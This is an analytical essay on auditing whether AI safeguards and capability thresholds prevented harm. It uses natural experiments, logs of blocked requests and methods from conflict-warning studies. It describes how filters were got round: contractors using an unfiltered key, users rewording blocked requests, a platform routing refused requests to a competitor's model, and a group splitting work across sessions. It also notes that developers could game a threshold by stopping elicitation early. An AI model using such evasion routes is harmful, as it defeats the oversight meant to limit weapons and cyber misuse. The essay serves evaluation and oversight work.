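
### Contractors are not the public

The limit of 6 in 100,000 applies to contractors, who are paid to do assigned tasks and know that the company may read what they write. They therefore probably include fewer would-be attackers than the public does. If attackers are ten times as common among the public, the corresponding limit for ordinary users is 60 in 100,000. The weak screening could instead have raised the share of attackers among contractors by attracting people who wanted access, but they would have had to discover that the filters were off, which Anthropic itself didn't know. A model known to be unprotected would attract people who had no reason to become contractors.

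The models' training to refuse dangerous requests also still applied. Opus 4 would have had this training under the older ASL-2 protections too, so a model with refusal training but without the extra filters is the right comparison for an auditor asking whether those filters were necessary. It provides little evidence about a model with neither filters nor refusals, which a thief could make from stolen weights.

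In a smaller incident, a few contractors exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview without biological filters. Anthropic confirmed this in April 2026 after an outside tip and closed the route the same day. Its review of the logs found no sign of weapons work. An auditor can learn more from each of these contractors than from an average one, because they had already shown that they would break rules, but there were far too few of them to estimate a rate.

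The gap is better evidence about the reliability of the safeguards. In its February 2026 report, published while the filters were still off, Anthropic did not consider the feedback platforms as a possible source of risk. It has since raised its February rating for this kind of weapons risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also thinks the discovery makes other unknown gaps more likely, and Mowshowitz thinks this is the right thing to worry about.

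An auditor can account for such gaps when estimating *s*, the share of the risk that safeguards remove. Suppose a filter stops 95% of attempts wherever it runs, but attackers make a tenth of their attempts through a channel it doesn't cover. The filter then stops only 85.5% of all attempts, and the remaining risk is almost three times what the developer believes. The estimate of *s* should reflect the channels attackers use, which may differ from those ordinary users use because attackers look for uncovered ones.

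### Models on either side of a cutoff

Economists often use a rule with a cutoff as a natural experiment. If a college gives a scholarship to every applicant who scores at least 80, applicants with 79 and 81 are much alike except that only the latter get the money. A difference in how they do later is probably due to the scholarship. The method is called regression discontinuity. With *x* for the score, *c* for the cutoff and *Y* for the outcome, the effect is

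lim(*x*↓*c*) E[*Y* | *x*] − lim(*x*↑*c*) E[*Y* | *x*],

the average outcome just above the cutoff minus the average outcome just below it.

There are far too few models for an auditor to measure the effect of safeguards by comparing models that barely reached a capability threshold, and so got safeguards, with models that barely missed it. Suppose a model near the threshold has a 10% yearly chance of causing serious harm without safeguards and a 1% chance with them. By the formula used earlier for trials with people, an auditor would need about 97 models on each side, all with nearly the same score, to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. The leading developers together release perhaps a few dozen models a year, and most score far from any threshold.

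Developers also have more ways to influence the score than applicants to the college, who can only study harder. In 2024, Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days late so its teams could refine their elicitation, which tends to raise scores. A developer that wanted to avoid a trigger could stop refining elicitation early or move the cutoff, as developers have done several times. Models just below the threshold might then be no safer than those just above it, and the developers that stopped early might also be careless in other ways.

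An auditor can test for this by checking whether scores pile up just below a cutoff. Suppose 12 models from various developers score within a few points of the cutoff, and 10 of them fall below it. If each model were equally likely to land on either side, the chance of a split at least that uneven would be about 4%. That would justify requesting the testing logs, though it wouldn't prove manipulation.

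Most triggers also depend on more than one score. Anthropic had mixed results for Opus 4 and decided by judgment. When crossing a cutoff only makes safeguards more likely, the analyst divides the change in harm at the cutoff by the change in the share of models with safeguards. If that share rises from 20% to 80% and harm falls by 3 percentage points, the safeguards reduce harm by an estimated 3/0.6, or 5 points. Dividing by 0.6 also magnifies any error in the 3-point estimate.

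The method works much better on a filter that scores every request and blocks those above a cutoff, because the developer can compare thousands of accounts and doesn't have to exempt anyone. Suppose that 2,000 accounts send a first request that scores just below the cutoff, and 40 of them later send spam. Of another 2,000 whose first request scores just above it, 16 later send spam. Blocking then seems to have cut the share of accounts that send spam by 1.2 percentage points, with a 95% range of about 0.5 to 1.9. The developer should use only first requests, because blocked users can reword later ones until one passes. The result also applies only to requests near the cutoff, not to those with the highest scores, which matter most for weapons.

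### Developers that act at different times

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections on May 22, 2025, and OpenAI gave its first High rating in biology eight weeks later. If both companies already had equally capable models on the market in May, researchers could use those eight weeks to compare a protected model with an unprotected one. Economists would compare the change at one company with the change at the other, a method called difference-in-differences.

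Suppose that before Developer A adds a filter, its model and Developer B's are each involved in 40 incidents a month. Afterwards, A's model is involved in 25 and B's in 55. The method adds A's fall of 15 to B's rise of 15, which gives an estimate that the filter prevented 30 incidents a month. But the total is still 80. Most likely, the filter prevented no incidents and 15 attackers switched from A to B.

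The method assumes that developer A's filter has no effect on developer B's users, but attackers can choose any model. An auditor should therefore start with the total across all developers, including models with downloadable weights, whose use is hard to count.

Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse from December 2025 through August 2026. The misuse involved the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Its stronger Fable and Mythos models were involved only in one case of distillation, which means using a model's answers to train another. Attackers may have avoided the strongest models because of their filters, or they may not have needed them. They may also have lacked access, since Anthropic released Fable 5 only in June and offers Mythos 5 only by invitation. These explanations have different implications for the threshold, and the list of models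 isn't enough to tell which is right.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, according to rud.is, but Fable 5 has broader filters. Comparing them avoids the problem of finding two equally capable models. However, Fable 5 is open to the public while Anthropic selects the users of Mythos 5, so a difference in misuse could come from either the selection or the filters.

In August 2026, two leading developers responded differently to their strongest models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra because of its cyber capabilities, while Anthropic was using a model called Model 2 internally and had no plans to release it. Neither model was publicly available without safeguards at the time, so we can't learn from them what an unprotected release would have done. The two decisions were also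 probably not independent. One analyst told Axios that Anthropic would most likely reach artificial general intelligence first if it kept going internally while everyone else slowed down. A delay at one company can change how fast its rivals work, and a comparison between them would count that change as part of the effect.

### Open-weight models as a delayed comparison

A model with downloadable weights tends to eventually reach an ability that developers of closed models had put behind safeguards, and anyone can then run it without them. An auditor can then see, after a delay, roughly what would have happened if the closed models had been released without safeguards. If the kind of attack the threshold was meant to prevent becomes common within months, the earlier decision to apply safeguards was probably justified.

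The auditor needs to establish that the open model has the guarded ability. The rud.is blogger calls the open model GLM 5.3 as capable as Mythos 5, but marks this as an opinion. To check the claim, a team should run both models through the tests that caused the original trigger, with refusals removed and the same computing budget. Models with similar average scores may differ greatly on the guarded ability.

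The release of an open model also limits how much harm the safeguards on a closed one can have prevented. Suppose unprotected access carries a 10% yearly chance of a $10 billion catastrophe, and an equally capable open model is released six months after the closed one. Filters that remove 90% of the risk would then prevent about $450 million in expected damage during those six months (0.10 × 0.5 × 0.9 × $10 billion). After that, the filters would prevent much less, because attackers could use the open model.

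If nothing happens after the open release, the safeguards may have been unnecessary, or defenders may have used the extra months well. Anthropic gave selected organizations early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, its program for securing important software, and The Next Web reports that the project found 10,000 critical flaws in a month. Many of those flaws may be fixed by the time an open model could find them. This would be another case of the treatment paradox, since the trigger gave defenders time to make the repairs. An auditor can look for this by comparing organizations that had installed the repairs with those that hadn't. If only the organizations without the repairs suffer attacks, the delay was useful.

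An auditor could learn as little about biological weapons from a quiet period as from the ten quiet triggers, but cyberattacks are frequent enough for a change to show within weeks.

### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

Such a change seems to have occurred in autumn 2026. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported on September 22 that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to widely available hacking frameworks, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.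 These frameworks are programs, written for security testing, that let a model carry out an attack step by step. The most prominent, Artex, reportedly played a part in an attack on the European Commission.

It is tempting to conclude that open models had reached a guarded ability and that the predicted harm followed. But several other explanations would produce a similar rise, and each makes predictions that an auditor could check:

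| Possible cause | What investigators should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| More capable open models | Attacks increase soon after particular releases, and attackers mainly use those models |
| Better frameworks | Attackers also succeed with older models once they have the new software |
| Resold access to closed models | The developers' own logs contain the attacks |
| Publicity from the record number of patches | Most victims had not installed recent patches |
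| More reporting | Reports increase much faster than losses |

The resale explanation matters most for the comparison. An attacker who buys stolen access to a closed model may still face its filters, so those attacks would count as failures of existing safeguards and would be little evidence of what happens without them. GPT-6 Astra also came out on September 3, around the time the rise began. The timing alone is weak evidence that it caused the rise, because the NCSC mentioned cheap open models and many other things changed that month.

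More reporting probably accounts for part of the rise, since months of warnings have given organizations more reason to look for AI. An auditor can check this against records that count breaches whether or not they involved AI. Suppose a country's privacy regulator received 50 breach reports a day in October 2026, up from 10 a day in the spring. More reporting could hardly explain a fivefold increase by itself. But a single breach at a company that handles data for hundreds of others could produce hundreds of reports, so the auditor should also ask for the number of separate attacks, and for the figures from October 2025 to rule out a seasonal pattern.

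NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) reports that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness and that their tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked before. This fits NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), which expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient without changing their goals. In December, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned of much stronger abilities, but in frontier models. The attackers the agency had described in November were mostly doing familiar things at lower cost.

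Few of the attacks seem to have required the ability to break into well-defended networks, so the rise is poor evidence about thresholds for that ability. It may be better evidence that those thresholds measure the wrong thing. At an assumed $1 million each, the 40 extra breaches a day in the invented example would cost about $14.6 billion over a year. That is far below the hundreds of billions in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but above the $10 billion that Karnofsky uses for a catastrophe. A threshold based on the cost of attacking a thousand poorly defended companies might capture this damage, while one based on the hardest network a model can enter would not.

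### When a developer loosens its safeguards

Developers sometimes relax their safeguards deliberately, and an auditor can then observe what happens. The largest recent case is Anthropic's move from restricted to public access. According to rud.is, Anthropic kept its Mythos models from general release until the safeguards for Fable 5 were ready. From June 2026, anyone could use Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5, with filters applied.

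If those filters had failed badly, misuse would probably have followed. Attacks had not risen markedly by late September, and Fable 5 was nearly absent from Anthropic's misuse cases through August, which is mildly reassuring. But three months is a short time, and Anthropic could list only the cases it had caught.

The change to Fable 5's biology filter in August was much narrower. Anthropic revised the written rules the filter learns from, describing benign uses in more detail, and asked internal and external experts for comments. It then retrained the filter and checked that it would still generally trigger on harmful requests and on research that could also be used for a weapon. The requests to study are those the old filter would have blocked but the new one allows. Anthropic can identify them by running the old filter in the background.

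Suppose 30,000 people send such requests over three months and careful follow-up finds no harm. At 95% confidence, fewer than 1 in 10,000 of these people were dangerous, and the old filter was probably too strict in blocking them. But Anthropic chose to allow these requests because it expected them to be benign, so finding no harm would not show that the requests it still blocks are harmless, or that the trigger in May 2025 was a false alarm. A single confirmed case of weapons work would be much more informative, because it would have come from the requests Anthropic considered safest to allow.

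## Reading what the safeguards stopped

Auditors can't observe the harm that safeguards prevented, but safeguards can leave a record of the attempts. A filter logs the requests it blocks, and a developer that bans someone usually knows what that person had asked for. An auditor can use these records as a substitute outcome, much as a doctor tracks blood pressure instead of waiting for strokes. This works only if the auditor can infer how much harm an attempt would have caused, which is much harder than counting attempts.

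The number of blocks mostly reflects how the developer has set its filter. Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions when it released Fable 5, so a block showed little more than that someone had asked one. The narrower filter it introduced in August 2026 triggered about 85% less often in the company's tests. A developer with 10,000 blocks a month would have about 1,500 after such a change, even if the number of attackers stayed the same.

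### From blocked requests to prevented harm

The auditor should first draw a random sample of blocked people rather than blocked requests. Fable 5 users can edit a blocked message and try again, according to an Anthropic help page, so one persistent student might account for fifty blocks. As with the contractor transcripts, reviewers also need each person's full history. OpenAI, like Anthropic, expects a weapons project to take weeks or months of questions, according to *Risky Business* by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats.

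Experts then judge each case without knowing whether the developer banned the account. They should estimate separately how likely the user is to intend harm and how likely the user would be to succeed with the model's help. To measure how often the experts are wrong, the auditor should mix in accounts whose purpose the developer already knows, such as those of red-teamers posing as attackers and researchers whose employers have vouched for them.

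The third step is to estimate what the model would have added. Vetted testers can ask the model the blocked questions with its safeguards off, then compare its answers with the help the user got instead. For example, when Fable 5's biology filter triggers, Opus 5 answers by default. Unless Opus 5's own filters also block the question, the user loses only the difference between the two models' answers.

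Finally, the auditor removes the people whom the filter blocked by mistake, because blocking an ordinary researcher prevents no harm. Suppose the filter blocked *N* people and a share *h* of them were hostile. If each hostile person had a chance *u* of succeeding with the unprotected model and *b* after the block, and a success costs *L*, the expected harm prevented is

*N* × *h* × (*u* − *b*) × *L*.

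### How the hostile share changes the estimate

Suppose a filter blocks 10,000 people in a year. As in the earlier example, the unprotected model raises an attacker's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.25%, a catastrophe costs $10 billion and the safeguards cost $50 million. The safeguards then prevent $15 million in expected harm for each attacker who has to fall back on ordinary resources.

| Share of blocked people who are hostile | Number of attackers | Harm prevented if none find another model | Harm prevented if 80% find one that is just as useful |
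|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 | $15 million | $3 million |
| 0.1% | 10 | $150 million | $30 million |
| 1% | 100 | $1.5 billion | $300 million |

The safeguards are worth their cost if at least 4 of the 10,000 people are attackers, or at least 17 if most attackers can switch to another model. Reading all 10,000 histories would not settle the matter, because experts make mistakes and almost everyone they judge is harmless. Let *c* be the share of attackers whom the experts recognize and *f* the share of harmless people whom they wrongly call hostile. The share they call hostile is *m* = *hc* + (1 − *h*)*f*, so the true share is

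*h* = (*m* − *f*) / (*c* − *f*).

Suppose the experts call 15 of the 10,000 people hostile, they recognize 70% of attackers, and no attacker switched. If they wrongly accuse one harmless person in 10,000, the group contains about 20 attackers and the filter prevented about $300 million in harm. If they wrongly accuse one in 1,000, the group contains about 7 attackers and the filter prevented about $110 million in harm. If they wrongly accuse one in 500, all 15 could be mistakes. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in 1,000, the experts would have to review about 3,000 known researchers without wrongly accusing any of them.

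Wrongly blocking people also adds to the cost of the safeguards. If each of them loses $5,000 worth of work, their losses account for the whole $50 million. OpenAI seems to have worried about this cost. The Decoder, summarizing a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that executives told staff the models should not refuse too often, because refusals could block health researchers.

### Five biological cases

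Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the September threat intelligence report mentioned earlier, describes five cases in which scientists used or tried to use Claude for biological research that could also contribute to a weapon. Anthropic banned the accounts it found.

| Subject of the research | What the filters did | What Claude contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Making a mosquito-borne virus spread and evade immunity better | Blocked the work on a grant application | Later, editorial help with research write-ups |
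| Adaptation of avian influenza to mammals | Confined the work to the weakest models, according to Anthropic | Mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design |
| How relatives of the smallpox virus evade immunity | Let the request through | A complete grant application in about an hour |
| Animal venoms, mainly for new medicines | Let most of the work through | Help with an atlas of venom molecules and software to optimize them |
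| Redesign of several toxins | Let most of the work through | Help with the research and with deliberately vague progress reports |

Anthropic did not claim that any of these scientists intended harm. It wrote that in highly technical fields with both peaceful and hostile uses, "it is not possible to reliably identify the intent of the user". The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* nevertheless reported that scientists had used the models to develop biological weapons. An auditor relying on that article would count all five cases as hostile, though Anthropic's account doesn't establish that any of them were.

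Even the scientists may not know what their work is for. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. Experts should therefore consider the institution as well as the individual. In the first case, Anthropic investigated further partly because the work would take place at a military research institute.

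Such judgments are also political. In *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, an Associated Press story carried by WDBO, the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun calls it uncomfortable for AI companies to make value judgments for society without democratic oversight. That is a good reason for the auditor to choose at least some of the experts.

Anthropic defines uplift in this report as how much more harm people caused with AI than they would have without it, and judges it by the speed, scale and depth of their work. It introduces this approach for cyberattacks, where greater speed and scale often directly lead to more victims. The connection is weaker in biology. Claude may have saved the person writing the smallpox-related application weeks of work, but an auditor can't tell from this how much more likely a weapon became.

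The ASL-3 trigger of May 2025 concerned people with basic scientific training. Anthropic also writes in the report that tests clearly showed Opus 4 to be well below the level at which it could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. An auditor could mistake this for evidence that the trigger was a false alarm, but it is about a different group of users.

### Reports from OpenAI and Google

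The Wall Street Journal investigation also covered requests that OpenAI's safeguards failed to stop. Pearl (2026) writes in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* that most of the requests concerned poisons, and that experts later judged some of ChatGPT's answers "deadly accurate". OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities. It says it refers credible threats to law enforcement, so if it followed its policy, it judged that none of these hundreds of people posed a credible threat. An auditor should ask how OpenAI reached that judgment and have experts review a sample of allowed requests alongside the blocked ones.

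According to The Decoder, OpenAI rated GPT-5 as high-risk in biology in summer 2025 and lowered the rating that autumn, although employees kept finding problematic answers after release. The file on the decision to lower the rating should show whether OpenAI took the users in these cases into account.

Developers can sometimes observe the results of influence operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) rates their reach on a six-point scale. In one case, a user linked to a Russian network generated seven posts with a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most popular had more than 150,000 views and the least popular had 57. OpenAI concluded that the number of followers probably mattered more than the use of AI. A ban would have cut off this network's supply of text but left its audience in place. OpenAI had less evidence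 about the results of a romance scam, where it relied mainly on what the scammers typed. They appeared to be making thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this.

Google has made a more direct claim of prevented harm. In May 2026, it announced that it had found an attacker with a zero-day exploit, which is a way to attack a software flaw unknown to defenders. Google believed AI had helped develop the exploit. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google wrote that its discovery "may have prevented" this. Hostile intent is much clearer here than in the biological cases. But Google credits its discovery of the exploit, not safeguards on a model, so the case doesn't help much in judging a capability threshold.

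### Deterrence and displacement

People who expect a filter to stop them may never try. If publicity about a developer's safeguards deters three out of four would-be attackers, the logs contain only the remaining quarter, and an estimate based on them will miss most of the harm prevented. The low number of attempts could then make the threshold look unnecessary, which is another form of the treatment paradox.

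An auditor can estimate deterrence by applying difference-in-differences to the number of attempts before and after a safeguard becomes public. *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X* (2026) compares treated and control accounts after a similar change on the social network X. The researchers collected account statuses weeks after the change, and X does not provide suspension dates, so they could not tell whether the change had led X to suspend more accounts. An AI developer should record the date of every ban, or an auditor may mistake bans for deterrence. An auditor may also mistake the effect of pricing for deterrence. Anthropic charges for some blocked requests to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and this could reduce the number of attempts per attacker without reducing the number of attackers.

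Displacement has the opposite effect, because an attacker who moves to another model appears in the logs as someone the safeguards stopped. In October 2025, ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI learned this only because the user came back. The posts OpenAI found had hardly any views, so even a refusal that ended the campaign would have prevented little.

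Anthropic's report contains several similar cases. The grant application on the mosquito-borne virus came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists, and its developer built a fallback that sent requests to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them. After Anthropic banned the associated accounts, the operator regained access within days. The Chinese AI company Zhipu tried to extract cyber abilities from Fable 5, gave up because of the safeguards, and moved to Opus 4.6 and another American developer's leading model, whose safeguards it considered weaker.

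Moving an attacker to a weaker model still prevents some harm. Anthropic says its filters forced the avian influenza researcher onto its weakest models, which substantially limited the uplift. That is plausible, but the researcher might have chosen those models because they were cheaper. The auditor should check whether the same person had first tried a stronger model and been blocked by the filters.

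A block may also come too late. Safeguards blocked many requests from a group in Yemen that was developing guided rockets, but the group got others through by hiding their purpose and splitting the work between sessions. Its one known test launch appears to have failed. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had built simulation software that worked without Claude, so the estimate of *b* has to include the help the group had already received.

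### The records an auditor would need

Published cases can't be used to estimate the hostile share, because developers choose them for being unusual. Anthropic states that its cases "aren't typical misuse". In a separate search of 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, covers two operations. A rate calculated from such reports would mainly reflect what the companies chose to publish.

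| Problem | Records that would help correct for it |
|---|---|
| Repeated attempts and shared accounts | Links between accounts, every retry, and the model that finally answered |
| Changes in the filter | The filter's version, score and cutoff for each request |
| Wrongly blocked research | Each reviewer's first rating, appeals, and later proof of identity |
| Deterrence | Weekly attempts by subject from before the safeguard became public, with dates of announcements, price changes and bans |
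| Displacement | Later activity by blocked users, including on other developers' models |
| Selected cases | A numbered list of every investigation, including those that found nothing |

Incident records from victims would also help, because they can include attackers who used another model or got past the filter. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) combines data from Gemini with investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident response business. An auditor could check how often the tools found at victims' sites match activity in a developer's logs.

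Some of these records may not exist. The platform for life scientists used a service that did not retain its customers' conversations, and Anthropic's filters logged nothing during the contractor gap. The auditor should list such channels and their share of traffic instead of assuming they contained no attacks.

Developers also need to cooperate to track displacement. They could compare hashes of payment details or other identifiers from banned accounts without exchanging customer lists. The matches would undercount displacement, since the platform's operator was using new identities within weeks of the ban.

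## Reconstructing cases as analysts of conflict warning do

An auditor studying triggers has to explain a single decision and can't use the statistical methods that would suit thousands of blocked requests. Scholars and intelligence analysts who study warnings of war do similar work. They take one crisis at a time and try to establish who warned whom, how leaders responded and what would probably have happened if nobody had acted.

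Analysts of conflict warning know the treatment paradox well. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, quotes the American intelligence officer Mary McCarthy, who wrote in 1994 that "most successful warnings appear to be false alarms" because they give leaders time to avert the threat. After 30 years as a warning analyst for the US Department of Defense, Grabo similarly wrote in *Warning Intelligence* (1987) that a country can rarely prove that a forecast saved it from disaster. McCarthy's "most" is a guess, since nobody can count the wars that didn't happen, but the record clearly overcounts false alarms. If four out of ten warnings were correct and leaders averted all four wars, the record would show ten false alarms instead of six.

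A record of apparent false alarms also tends to make leaders discount later warnings, which analysts call "cry-wolf syndrome." If no harm follows any of a developer's precautionary triggers, the developer may become slower to act, even if some of those triggers prevented harm.

Chan (1979), in *The Intelligence of Stupidity*, argued that judging warnings requires considering the policy context in which people make and use them, as well as their accuracy. Chan also warned that studies written after a disaster have important biases, a problem that became central to a long dispute about why leaders so often fail to act.

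### Were the warnings as good as they look?

The field calls this failure the warning-response gap. George and Holl's *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy* (1997), written for the Carnegie Corporation, was an influential early report on it. On the usual account, leaders receive good warnings and ignore them. Betts applied this to military history in *Surprise Attack*, arguing that surprise attacks occur because political leaders don't believe their intelligence services. Stalin, for example, had abundant warning of the German invasion in 1941. In an earlier article, *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), Betts had blamed major failures mainly on leaders' psychology rather than on analysts overlooking relevant data.

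Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019), in *Conflict Warnings as Persuasion Attempts*, treat a warning as an attempt to persuade, which may fail because the warning was poor. In another chapter of their book, *(Mis-)identifying Warnings and the Problem of Hindsight Bias*, they re-examine the Rwandan genocide of 1994, the standard example of leaders ignoring plentiful warnings. They find that most of the sources other scholars cite did not contain a warning, and that together these sources were more ambiguous than the scholars had claimed. They attribute the mistake partly to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as predictable once it has happened.

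Analysts of conflict warning rely on the difference between a warning and an indication, which Grabo defines as a symptom of what may occur. Troops moving toward a border are an indication. To give a warning, an analyst also has to tell leaders what is likely to happen, why it matters to them and what they could do. Claude Opus 4's score on the long virology task, just above Anthropic's cutoff, was an indication. It would have become a warning once an evaluator wrote that the model might get a novice past a stage where most people fail, and that Anthropic should turn on its filters before release.

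An auditor who ignores this difference will find neglected warnings for many harmless models. Suppose a developer has 20 evaluators assess each of 30 harmless models, and each evaluator has a 5% chance of writing a worried message about any given model. About 19 of the 30 models will have at least one such message. If the next model causes a disaster and investigators find a worried message about it, they have learned very little, because almost two-thirds of the harmless models have one too. The auditor should run the same search on the files of models that caused no trouble.

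Counting only warnings that nobody could have misread doesn't help. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (2024) describes a planning session at which US officers argued for more than 90 minutes about what an "unambiguous warning" would be, and got no closer to agreement. Before asking whether a warning was clear, an auditor should write down what a clear one would have had to contain.

Both sides of the dispute may be right, but about different cases. Betts studied attacks by armies, which have to assemble before they strike, while mass killing by militias may leave fewer signs that outsiders can interpret. Meyer and Otto (2016), in *How to warn*, object to a literature that treats political will as the crucial variable and the warning itself as unproblematic, though they don't deny that political will matters. So an auditor who finds that an AI company's leaders failed to act should look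 at what the evaluators told them before blaming the leaders.

### Grading a warning in three parts

Ikani argues that labels such as "warning failure" don't show where the process broke down. If analysts detect a threat and report it clearly but leaders ignore the warning, reforming the analysts won't help. Ikani's typology therefore grades three dimensions separately: analysis of the threat, communication within the organization, and political reception by the people who can act.

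| Grade | Analysis | Communication | Political reception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full success | Accurate | Reaches decision-makers effectively | Leaders accept the warning, consider action and have time to avert or reduce the threat |
| Near success | Nearly complete, with minor errors | Slightly late, but in time to act | Leaders understand it well enough and have effective options |
| Moderate success or failure | Incomplete or partly wrong | Delay or confusion limits the options | Bias limits the response, but leaders take some action |
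| Significant failure | Inaccurate or vague | Too late for the full range of options | Leaders take only limited action |
| Complete failure | No meaningful warning in time | Doesn't reach leaders in time | Leaders don't understand it, have no options or can't agree, so the response is late or absent |

Leaders can get a good grade for reception either by following a warning or by taking it seriously and rejecting it on its merits. A company that dismisses an evaluator's concern after checking the data therefore scores higher on reception than one that dismisses it because the evaluator always worries.

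One of Ikani's cases is the European Union before Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014. The EU has no intelligence service that collects its own information, and only 14% of 905 international relations scholars polled just before the annexation thought it likely. Even so, in October 2013 the EU delegation in Moscow warned that Russia might respond through Crimea if Ukraine signed an agreement with the EU. In January and February 2014, an EU consulate in Crimea reported troop movements. Ikani grades the analysis a moderate success or failure.

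Communication counts as a near success because the warnings reached the right forums, including the meetings of EU foreign ministers, where the Polish and Swedish ministers pressed the point for months. Reception was a significant failure because other governments regarded the two ministers as "Russia hawks" and discounted their warnings, and several countries didn't want to endanger their energy interests in Russia.

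The grade of near success for communication seems generous. The reports of troop movements came only weeks before the annexation, arguably too late for the full range of options, which would make the grade a significant failure. Some of the evidence for good analysis also looks weaker by the standard of Meyer and his co-authors. An EU intelligence expert accurately predicted that Ukraine's president might refuse to sign and that protests could follow, but this wasn't a warning that Russia would take Crimea. Two people should therefore grade each case independently and publish their disagreements, as red teams should when they rate models.

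A warning can also reach the people who need it too late. In another case, Ikani grades US agencies' detection of Russian hackers in the Democratic National Committee's network in 2015 a full success. But when an FBI agent phoned the committee, the operator transferred the call to a general help desk. The committee did not cooperate fully until nine months later, and Ikani grades communication a significant failure. A test result left in a queue until after a model's release would deserve the same grade.

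### Filling in the grid for a capability threshold

The typology needs two changes before an auditor can use it on a threshold. All three cases that Ikani grades in full ended in the feared harm, so Ikani could compare the analysis with what happened. An auditor can't do this after a quiet trigger. The grade for analysis should instead depend on whether the evidence available at the time justified the conclusion, with a separate note on what later retests found.

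Ikani also leaves out whether the response worked. Leaders earn full marks for considering appropriate action in time, even if it fails. This is reasonable when the question is how well an intelligence service performed. But a capability threshold exists to bring in safeguards, so the auditor should add a fourth dimension for the response. For Anthropic's trigger in May 2025, the public evidence suggests grades like these:

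| Dimension | Public evidence | Provisional grade |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | Anthropic acknowledged that it could not rule out the danger, but its tests gave mixed results and no model could have reached one of its cutoffs | Moderate |
| Communication | Preparations began before the model was finished, but outsiders can't see who told the leadership what, or when | Near success at best |
| Reception | Leaders accepted the doubt and activated the protections at release | Full success |
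| Response | The filters ran for the public but missed contractors for 11 months | Moderate |

Without the fourth row, this trigger would look like a clear success. The grid also shows which evidence the auditor should request next. Emails dating the first serious concern to months before the release could raise or lower the communication grade, depending on how quickly the concern reached someone who could delay the release. They would hardly affect the analysis grade.

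An overall grade would hide all this. Ikani expects trade-offs between the dimensions, such as when analysts simplify a finding so that leaders will listen. A developer faces the same trade-off when it summarizes a page of uncertain test results as "can't rule out". The phrase gets attention, but it could describe a model with a 40% chance of being dangerous or one with a 2% chance.

### Working out what would have happened

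The grid describes how a warning traveled. It can't establish whether the danger was real or whether the response stopped it. For that, an investigator has to reconstruct the counterfactual, which takes four steps:

1. Trace the decisions through documents written at the time.
2. State the causal path that the response is supposed to have interrupted, link by link.
3. Find comparable cases in which nobody responded.
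4. Look for evidence that would count against the proposed path.

Ikani used process tracing, a form of the first step, to work out which warnings went to whom and when from 23 public records, including inquiries and leaked classified documents. Investigators of a quiet case usually run into trouble with the other steps.

In November 1992, during the war in Bosnia, the president of newly independent Macedonia asked the United Nations to send observers. In December, the Security Council approved the UN's first purely preventive deployment, in which peacekeepers arrive before any fighting. About 1,000 soldiers from the Nordic countries and later the United States patrolled Macedonia's borders with Serbia and Albania. They stayed until early 1999, and no war broke out in Macedonia during those years. *Opportunities Missed, Opportunities Seized* (Jentleson, 1999) includes Macedonia among ten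 cases for studying why preventive diplomacy succeeds or fails.

Supporters of the mission often describe it as the UN's clearest preventive success. Skeptics reply that Serbia may never have intended to attack. Part of the disagreement disappears once each side states which path to conflict it has in mind. In one, Serbian troops cross the border, deliberately or after a minor clash, and neighboring countries are drawn in. In another, tension between the Macedonian majority and the large Albanian minority turns into an armed revolt. Soldiers on the border could directly interrupt an invasion, but they could do much less about a revolt beyond slowing the flow of weapons and fighters from outside. Other organizations did most of the mediation between the two communities.

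The best evidence for the invasion path is an incident in June 1994. Yugoslav soldiers occupied a hill on the Macedonian side of the border, and the UN commander negotiated their withdrawal. This is a documented case of the mission stopping a small clash from escalating, which is one link in that path. But the Yugoslav army had left Macedonia peacefully in early 1992, when it could have stayed, and Serbia was already supporting two wars elsewhere. In December 1992, the United States also threatened Serbia with force if it started a conflict in Kosovo. If Serbia's leaders did want to attack Macedonia, that threat may have done more to deter them than 1,000 lightly armed peacekeepers did.

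Lebow and Stein (1990) found the same difficulty in two prominent studies of deterrence. To count a case as a success, a researcher has to know that the other side intended to attack, which is hard to infer when no attack came.

### What counts as evidence against the story

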